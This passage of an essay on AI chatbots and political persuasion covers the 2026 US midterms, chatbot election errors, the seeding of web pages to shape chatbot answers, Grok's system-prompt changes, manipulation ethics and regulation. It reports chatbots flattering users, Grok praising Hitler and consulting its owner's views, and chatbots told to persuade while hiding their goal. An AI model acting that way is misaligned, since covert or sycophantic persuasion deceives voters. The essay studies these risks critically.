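These figures support Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The texting firm, the group in Wisconsin and the researchers on Meta each got roughly one reply or conversation for every 100 people or texts. At that rate, if one in 25 of the people who talk to a chatbot switches, a campaign gains 4 votes for every 10,000 people it contacts. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that to 8, while getting everybody to reply to the original chatbot would raise it to 400.

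*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) applies the same reasoning to politics in general. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them.

One reply is that people already bring political questions to chatbots without a campaign having to reach them. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours one September evening going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He already used it to plan meals and look for work. About a quarter of Americans use a chatbot every day (Pew Research Center, 2026). Companies that run popular assistants therefore don't have to pay for attention, which was the largest cost in Chen and colleagues' calculation.

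This reply is good, but it applies to the companies, not to campaigns. A candidate can't instruct ChatGPT to argue for her. Johnson also chose the subject and told the assistant what he believed, so his situation differed from that of someone talking to a chatbot instructed to change his mind.

### How many voters asked

Estimates of how many people asked chatbots about the election vary widely. In a May poll, 15 per cent of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). In October, a Pew survey found that 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). A third survey, cited in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, found that two in five Americans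 had used AI tools to search for election information.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the surveys asked. "AI tools" could include the summaries that Google shows above its search results, which many people read without choosing to use AI. Pew asked only about chatbots and one election. Even Pew's figure amounts to about 21 million people, roughly 600 times the number of conversations that the texting firm reported.

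Most people who asked chatbots about the election probably wanted facts. The political scientist Jonathan Nagler examined questions people asked Grok and ChatGPT and found that 5 to 18 per cent were political, depending on the dataset. They asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

### Errors about voting and candidates

If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong date, a candidate can lose a vote without anyone's opinion changing. When researchers at Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Google's Gemini about voting in Pennsylvania, it gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot, a week after the real deadline.

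NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a larger test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have misled voters, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about a third of the time, Copilot's a quarter and ChatGPT's a tenth. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly tested Claude through a programming interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said they had got similar results on the ordinary website.

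Other tests produced quite different figures. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots' answers about voter eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting were mostly 92 to 95 per cent accurate. Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40 per cent of answers to election questions. A long answer about a candidate with 20 correct statements and one mistake would count towards that 40 per cent, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets a simple question wrong.

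Greene also found that the answers were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Errors concentrated in one group of voters are more likely to affect a result than the same number spread evenly, because groups often vote differently.

The assistants did better with conspiracy theories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which they consistently pushed back against them, including the claim that voting machines were rigged. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves, so they were little help to a voter who asked whether a clip was real.

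### Chatbots as voting advisers

NPR also asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters the names of candidates who matched their stated views.

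Such a list is more like advice from a well-informed friend than an attempt to change what the voter wants. It may be most useful for minor offices that newspapers barely cover. The voter still depends on the chatbot to match candidates to her views correctly. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, also worries that the chatbot will select facts that favour the way she was already leaning, so that she becomes more confident without learning much. This would be a political form of the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in personal advice.

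Tests in other countries show how badly chatbots can match voters to parties. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes a study of Hungary's 2026 election by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe. The researchers gave ChatGPT a detailed description of a voter who agreed with Tisza, the main opposition party, and in 90 per cent of tests it failed to recommend Tisza. The party had grown quickly since 2024, so the model may have learned from text in which the party was unimportant. In 2025, a Dutch regulator found that four chatbots directed voters to one of two parties in 56 per cent of conversations, although the Dutch parliament has many parties.

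A chatbot can therefore favour a party without being told to. Because millions of people use the same few models, such an error won't average out as the mistakes of individual advisers might. Nobody has shown that these answers changed how anyone voted, and Tisza won the Hungarian election.

### Candidates who write for chatbots

Candidates can try to influence chatbots' answers by changing what the chatbots find on the web. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a system from the liberal group Run for Something that tracks chatbots' answers about a candidate. In the race for one seat on a Denver transport board, the chatbots seemed to have no information about the election. The candidate arranged for Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, to carry profiles of him and his opponents so that it would list the race.

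Missouri candidate Dustin Lloyd published a question-and-answer page on his website, and chatbots then began to link his background to his policies. If the page is accurate, this is harmless and may inform voters. But the same technique works for false claims. A BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post that called him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's summaries were repeating parts of it, though Claude was not.

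Publishing web pages to influence chatbots' answers probably works best where little else has been published. A new page about an obscure candidate may be the only one a chatbot finds, while a page about a president competes with millions. Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources when people asked about attacks on a candidate than when they asked other questions. A voter who reads an attack on a website can at least see who wrote it, but the same attack in a chatbot's answer may look like an impartial researcher's conclusion unless she checks the link.

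### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspected that their real purpose was to feed false claims to language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time.

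Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They found that only 5 per cent of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. These references appeared mainly on subjects with little reliable coverage. On this account, the chatbots cited the network because better sources were lacking, and the solution is to publish more reliable information.

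The two studies used different questions and models, so neither percentage is a general rate. A case from the last days of the 2026 campaign fits the second explanation fairly well. A video, probably altered with AI, showed a supposed former student accusing the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct. The claim resembled Russian disinformation, and when NewsGuard asked about it, Gemini, Copilot and Google's search summary all repeated it. AFP asked about it later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked it, and the assistants cited the fact-checkers.

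Even if a lack of reliable information is the cause, outsiders can still exploit it. They can invent a claim and release it too close to an election for anyone to examine it, though Talarico won anyway.

### Changes to Grok in May and July 2025

The owner of an assistant controls its answers more directly than any candidate or foreign government, because changing its instructions can change the answers everyone gets at once. On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies to users of X began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in response to unrelated questions. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political subject. The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts.

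In July, after Musk had complained about Grok's answers, xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company apologised and blamed instructions, active for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extreme posts by X users. Later that month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it should find out what its maker thought. If so, an owner's views can influence a chatbot's answers without anyone instructing it to follow them.

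These episodes are good evidence that a few lines of text can change what a popular assistant says about politics, but they don't show that any user changed his mind. Both faults became public quickly, partly because Grok posted its answers on X, where anyone could read them. An instruction to describe one party's candidates a little less warmly in private conversations would be much harder to notice.

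Such an instruction might have more effect than the hidden persuasion in Kalla's experiment, because people who ask an assistant to explain their ballot raise the subject themselves, while they are deciding how to vote. An assistant's owner also already has an audience, whereas RTLM's owners needed control of a transmitter and government support to reach most of theirs. But the assistant's users can easily switch to a competitor if they notice a bias.

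Before the midterms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies on how their chatbots should answer questions about elections. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, did not, according to NPR. Outsiders can check a chatbot's answers against its company's published policy, but the policy doesn't show them the instructions behind those answers.

### Assessments after the vote

No study published by the end of November 2026 had measured whether chatbots changed the result of any race. Most assessments after the vote were about AI-generated advertisements, on which campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million. More than 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists said the advertisements had not been pivotal, partly because many were absurd.

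Their judgement is plausible but not a measurement. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* notes that the Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Without the advertisements, the Republicans might have lost by more or by less. The evidence on foreign campaigns is a little more direct. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles, which again suggests that reaching people is the hard part.

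The lack of a measured effect from chatbots is weak evidence that they had none, because ordinary methods could not detect a small one. If 1 per cent of people answer a campaign's texts and one in 25 of those people switches their vote, the texts move the vote by 0.04 percentage points. To detect a change that small reliably, a campaign would have to compare about 25 million people who received the texts with 25 million who did not.

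A better experiment would wait until people replied, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that argued for the candidate or one that discussed something else. The comparison would include only people who had agreed to talk, so the expected difference would be 4 points instead of 0.04, and about 2,500 people in each group would be enough. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to ask people how they had voted. The firm that spoke to CBS News had enough conversations for such a trial even if only one person in seven had answered that question.

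## What is new in kind and what is new in degree

The table compares the ten cases on the five questions about reach, knowledge, adaptation, effect and visibility.

| Case | Reach | Knowledge of the person | Adaptation | Effect | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in Germany and Rwanda | Anyone with reception who tuned in | None | Same message for all | About a tenth of participation in the Rwandan genocide | In Rwanda, few people, at the risk of death |
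| Fox News in 2000 | Viewers in towns with the channel | None | Same message for all | 0.4 to 0.7 points of the vote | Rival channels, the same day |
| Cambridge Analytica | Unknown share of 30 million profiled voters | Predicted personality and party, shopping data | Groups chosen in advance | Unknown | Anyone who happened to see the advertisement |
| Ranked feeds | Half of American adults get some news this way | Record of clicks, replies and viewing | New order within minutes, from existing posts | About 2 points after a week, 5 to 7 on some questions after seven weeks | Anyone can answer a post, but nobody sees another user's ranking |
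| Chatbots arguing politics | Paid volunteers | What the user types | Every reply | 9.4 points on British issues, about two-fifths of it left after a month | Only the user |
| Chatbots against human experts | Paid volunteers | What the user types | Every reply | 12.9 points, with 1.9 left after five to ten months | Only the user |
| Chatbots and conspiracy theories | Mostly paid volunteers | The user's reasons for believing | Every reply | Belief down by 12 to 17 points, or up by as much as 23 | Only the user |
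| Hidden persuasion | Reddit users, e-book shoppers, users of a modified chatbot | From nothing to guesses based on 100 past posts | Every reply or comment | 1 point in eight weeks on a policy, but sponsored sales up from 22% to 61% | Anyone on Reddit, only the user elsewhere |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | About 500 million weekly users | Current and earlier conversations | Every reply, towards agreement | Not measured | Only the user |
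| Chatbots in the 2026 midterms | 8% of adults asked about the election, and about 1% answered campaign texts | What the voter types | Every reply | Not measured | Only the user |

The effects are measured in different units, so the rows can't be ranked. But no case since RTLM combines a large audience with a large measured effect. Feeds reach half of American adults and move opinions by a few points. Chatbots have moved opinions much further, but among people who were paid to talk to them. ChatGPT has a large audience, but nobody has measured its effect on users' political beliefs.

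### Features with close precedents

The printing press made text cheap to distribute, and email made it almost free. Chatbots now make conversation cheap too, which is a difference in degree. The canvassers who competed against AI cost £140 an hour, and a campaign paying that much will talk only to the voters it most needs. With a chatbot, it can afford to talk to anyone who replies, although few people do.

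The volume of claims also has a precedent. Competitive debaters have long tried to make more arguments than their opponents have time to answer, and critics of the creationist Duane Gish named this tactic the Gish gallop. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims whoever made them, which suggests that the extra volume exploits an existing weakness and is new in degree rather than in kind. Without its advantage in speed and length, AI only tied with coached debaters.

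The ability to reply live is new for mass media, though canvassers already had it. It also seems to account for only part of a chatbot's effect, since a written message from the same model was about two-thirds as effective as a conversation.

Using knowledge of individuals to persuade them is older still. In nineteenth-century American cities, party workers knew which families on their streets needed coal or a job, and what would win their votes. Chatbots can know other things about far more people, but in the British study personal data added only 0.4 points. So far this is a small difference in degree, except perhaps when a chatbot uses its memory to agree with someone.

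Influence can spread without an author, as a rumour does. People retell the versions they enjoy, so the rumour gets more exciting although nobody planned it. A ranked feed speeds this up, but the company that runs it can change the ranking weights, so there is always someone to hold responsible, unlike with a rumour. Harari's claim that AI creates ideas, instead of only spreading them, is a better candidate for a difference in kind. A language model can write an argument that no person has made, but listeners can test it like any other, so its origin alone does not make it more dangerous.

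A financial adviser who earns a secret commission is an even closer precedent for the sponsored chatbot in the e-book experiment. Many countries require such advisers to disclose their commissions or to put the client first, and lawmakers could extend these duties to chatbots. The client's suspicion is harder to carry over, because people know that an adviser has to earn a living but may not think that a chatbot has an interest at stake.

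### Private conversations under one owner

The two remaining features come closer to a difference in kind, because each weakens a defence that worked against older media.

One difference is that a chatbot's arguments are harder to rebut in public. Some American campaigns have used push polls, telephone calls that pose as opinion surveys to spread a rumour. The calls are private but scripted, so an opponent who gets a recording of one knows what thousands of voters heard and can answer it. A chatbot writes a new argument for each person, so one leaked transcript reveals little about what other people were told. Journalists and researchers can test a public assistant by asking it questions, as NPR did before the midterms, but they can't repeat the conversations that real users had.

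The other is that one owner is behind many conversations. A newspaper chain also has one owner, but its readers can compare copies. The medieval Catholic Church is a better precedent. From 1215 it required believers to confess at least once a year, so a single institution had private, personal conversations with most of western Europe. It worked through priests, which limited its power to persuade. They could misunderstand an instruction, ignore it or tell other people about it, and new instructions took months to reach them.

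A company can change its AI assistant's answers to everyone in minutes, without needing many people to pass on the new message. Dictators do need many people to carry out their orders, and the possibility that those people will refuse has limited their power. The message of the Rwandan radio station RTLM, for example, reached many of the militias' recruits through local leaders, any of whom could have kept quiet. Employees of an AI company can still object or leak information, but there are far fewer of them.

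Persuasion that is new in kind does not necessarily have a large effect. The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 reached many users at once, but there is no evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

### Why good reasons can still be a threat

Most of the successful chatbots supplied facts and arguments. If people change their minds because they hear good reasons, it is not obvious what is wrong with that. It is how education works, and the people who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot were presumably better off.

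In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, argued that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator covertly exploits someone's weaknesses to steer a decision, so the person's choice is no longer fully her own. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, so the person knows that someone is trying to influence her.

True statements can mislead a listener who doesn't know why they were chosen. Suppose there are 40 equally strong facts about a proposed bypass, 20 for it and 20 against. A neutral adviser who picks ten at random will usually mention about five on each side. An advocate for the bypass will mention ten in favour. If the listener thinks she is neutral, he will wrongly conclude that the case for the bypass is overwhelming, even though everything he heard was true. If he knows her purpose, he will expect her to find ten points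 in favour and will wonder what she left out. By hiding her purpose, she withholds evidence he needs to judge what she tells him.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation has two weaknesses. It requires the influence to be hidden, but most people would call a relative manipulative even if he openly used guilt to get his way. It also treats manipulation as intentional, which makes it hard to apply to a feed that nobody designed to mislead.

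In 2024, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguished rational persuasion from manipulation and listed mechanisms through which an AI system can influence people, including flattery that builds trust, a humanlike manner, personalisation and deception. A developer can look for these mechanisms in a system without first deciding whether anyone intended them. But the boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is still hard to draw in practice. For example, a chatbot might use only true, relevant facts, but more of them than the listener has time to assess.

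Mercier is less worried because he thinks people are good at assessing what they hear. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that humans evolved to check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the speaker is competent, and whether the speaker's interests conflict with theirs. He thinks they are more likely to reject true information than to accept false information. He concludes that most mass persuasion fails and that propaganda succeeds mainly where it tells people what they already think. The German radio study supports him, since it found that Nazi propaganda backfired where anti-Semitism was weak.

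On Mercier's view, chatbots change minds because they give people arguments, and that is a sign of reason rather than gullibility. The evidence partly supports this. Chatbots became less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts, as Mercier would expect, but false claims worked about as well as true ones. People can check a claim about their own street against experience, but not a statistic about another country's housing. For the statistic, they have to rely on what they know about the source, and if a chatbot's purpose is hidden, they have no reason to be suspicious.

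### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Another way to judge an influence is to compare it with one that most people accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its views again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's views on taxes.

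The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models, either about one group of these proposals or about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. After conversations about the proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so it came from discussing the subject and not just from using a chatbot.

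Hewitt and colleagues regard this as initial evidence that ordinary chatbots have a broadly desirable influence, but they acknowledge another possible explanation. Experts chose the briefing materials for the polls, and the models learned from a great deal of expert writing, so both may have passed on the same educated opinion. Also, half of the topics were about chatbots, a subject on which the models are hardly neutral.

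The chatbots also left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged, while deliberation in the polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain the difference, because a chatbot agrees with its user more readily than a political opponent would.

The study helps explain why reasons might be a threat. It suggests that a chatbot not told to take sides has an influence fairly similar to that of an open discussion. The danger comes mainly from whoever tells it to take a side.

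### Labels, warnings and a short lesson

If a hidden purpose is the problem, revealing it should help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies under instructions to use facts and conceal its goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and the third saw that notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

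Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points when people could also read the chatbot's instructions. The AI label failed because people already knew what it said. Even in the group without a label, at least 98 per cent knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Knowing its purpose made people argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative, but hardly any angrier. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

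So about half of this chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing its purpose. The listener in the bypass example would react the same way, giving one-sided evidence less weight without ignoring it. The result also counts against a strong form of premise 3, the claim that people cannot resist influence they have detected.

Earlier warnings, such as the labels on sponsored e-books and the pop-up about microtargeting, did much less. Perhaps people react more strongly when they learn of an order to deceive them than when they see a routine notice. They may also have cared too little about the e-books to resist.

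That explanation is incomplete, because a much simpler warning also worked. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a few sentences to read before the conversation, explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present only one side of an issue. This reduced opinion change by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

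The true reduction may be larger. The chatbots usually argued against a participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time. Some of the 8.4-point change in the group without a warning may therefore not have come from persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented that part. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it measured opinions only once, straight after the conversation. People might also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

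Unlike disclosure, this lesson doesn't need the persuader's cooperation. A campaign may obey a law requiring it to publish its chatbot's instructions, but a foreign intelligence agency will not. A school can teach the lesson without knowing who will try to mislead its pupils.

A defence can also work too well. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, along with accurate information about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive.

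This warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent. The share of people who completely gave up their original belief fell from 34 to 22 per cent. People who were warned wrote more and argued more, rather than tuning out. The chatbot had the same arguments as before, and by the economists' standard it was right, so the warning made people less likely to accept a correction. A politician who calls every chatbot biased could keep his supporters from correcting their mistakes in the same way.

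A milder notice, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general but cut persuasion by half. The wording may explain the difference, since the milder notice described a flaw that companies try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described a motive. People seem to discount a source more when they think somebody is using it against them.

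None of these experiments tested whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halves the influence of every chatbot also makes people less likely to believe the accurate ones, so it does more harm than good if most chatbots inform people rather than mislead them.

### Voters' dislike of AI outreach

Campaigns may also hold back because voters object. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them, then described a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them about it through either a person or a chatbot.

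People rated outreach by chatbot as less acceptable than outreach by a person, by 0.58 points on seven-point scales in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation responsible and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns, but they were just as willing to join the conversation. In Britain, the chatbot was relatively more appealing to people who normally avoid talking about politics, possibly because they find it less awkward to disagree with a machine.

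This dislike therefore hurts the campaign more than it protects the voter. It discourages open campaigns from using chatbots and encourages unscrupulous ones to hide them. The participants were also reacting to a description, and may feel differently about a real conversation they enjoy.

### What the catastrophic version would need

Societies usually find some of their mistakes, as when journalists expose a lie, scientists fail to reproduce a result, or voters remove a government. In the catastrophic version of the worry, which goes far beyond a lost election, machine persuasion damages this process so that people can no longer discover or correct their mistakes.

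The measured effects fade too quickly to do this alone. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject. Each adds 9 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The total then approaches 15 points just after a conversation, which is 9/(1 − 0.4), and 6 points just before the next. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because a small part of the effect seems to last much longer than a month. But it would level off, and a rival's chatbot could cancel it.

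This would become a danger to a whole society only if most people often had such conversations about subjects that matter politically. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, the policy probably seldom came up. The conversations would also have to push people in the same direction. That is easier to imagine, since Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from different companies changed people's views in very similar ways.

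Agreement between models matters because correcting errors depends on independent sources. Suppose that 101 newspapers each get a question wrong one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will almost never be wrong together. If they all rely on the same model, with the same error rate, they will all be wrong together one time in five, and none will be able to correct the others. Plenty of independent sources still exist. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler within days, and said so in public. Errors would persist only if the people who normally catch them relied on the same systems or lost their audience.

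Finally, someone would need the power to stop corrections from having any effect. In this respect, catastrophic machine persuasion looks more like Rwanda than like any chatbot experiment. A government that controlled the main assistants, closed rival media and punished dissent could do great harm with existing models, more than a much more persuasive model would do in a country where the opponents of whoever used it had models of their own.

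The exception would be a system so persuasive that it could create these conditions itself, by winning over the officials, journalists and judges who stood in its way. No system measured so far is close to that persuasive. Even the most persuasive conversations in the British study moved opponents by only about a quarter of the scale, on issues where they had little to lose. Extra claims brought diminishing returns, so a system would need something other than more claims to become that persuasive.

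Kissinger's worry suggests a slower route, in which people stop checking things because machines usually get them right. No one would have to persuade them of anything. The experiments lasted weeks at most, so they provide hardly any evidence about this route.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. A model would reach "Critical", the highest level for persuasion, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

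In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Experts disagreed about the decision. One told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before a model's release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to provide much of the response, but did not think this excused the company.

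On the present evidence, persuasion fails the fifth criterion, because it works slowly and people can usually undo its effects. But a slow harm becomes irremediable if it damages people's means of correcting it, and a company that has stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade is less likely to notice that happening. By 2025 persuasion was also easier to measure than most of the risks that OpenAI kept tracking.

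OpenAI still assesses persuasion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules, names harmful manipulation as one of four key risk categories. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces this to cybersecurity. In October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised its rules for model behaviour around five values, including human agency. It admitted that its current models did not yet fully follow the rules.

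Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It argues against very costly security measures, saying that such harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself.

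The two companies therefore agree that the harm is slow but disagree on whether to keep watching for it. The harm will be difficult to measure against one threshold. Google DeepMind reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that a model's success at manipulation in one domain did not predict its success in another, so a model could pass a test on investments and still be dangerous on politics.

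### Public assessments and European law

In February, a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report concluded that AI-written content could change beliefs about as well as human writing in experiments. It also found that people had used AI for manipulation outside experiments, but not yet widely. The report came out before the results of the contests with champion debaters, so it understates how persuasive AI is compared with humans in typed conversation.

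Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The article also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or poverty.

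The ban covers a system that has this effect even if that was not its objective, so it partly addresses unintended influence. But a regulator would have to show both the impairment and the harm. A chatbot that argues for a candidate with true but one-sided facts would probably escape the ban. It should escape if it is open about its purpose, because campaigners have always argued this way.

Article 50 of the same law has required chatbots to tell users that they are AI since 2 August 2026. This kind of label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A separate European regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how they target people, but it does not cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to chatbots, so that users learn a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is AI. Because an operator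 could lie about the purpose, they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.
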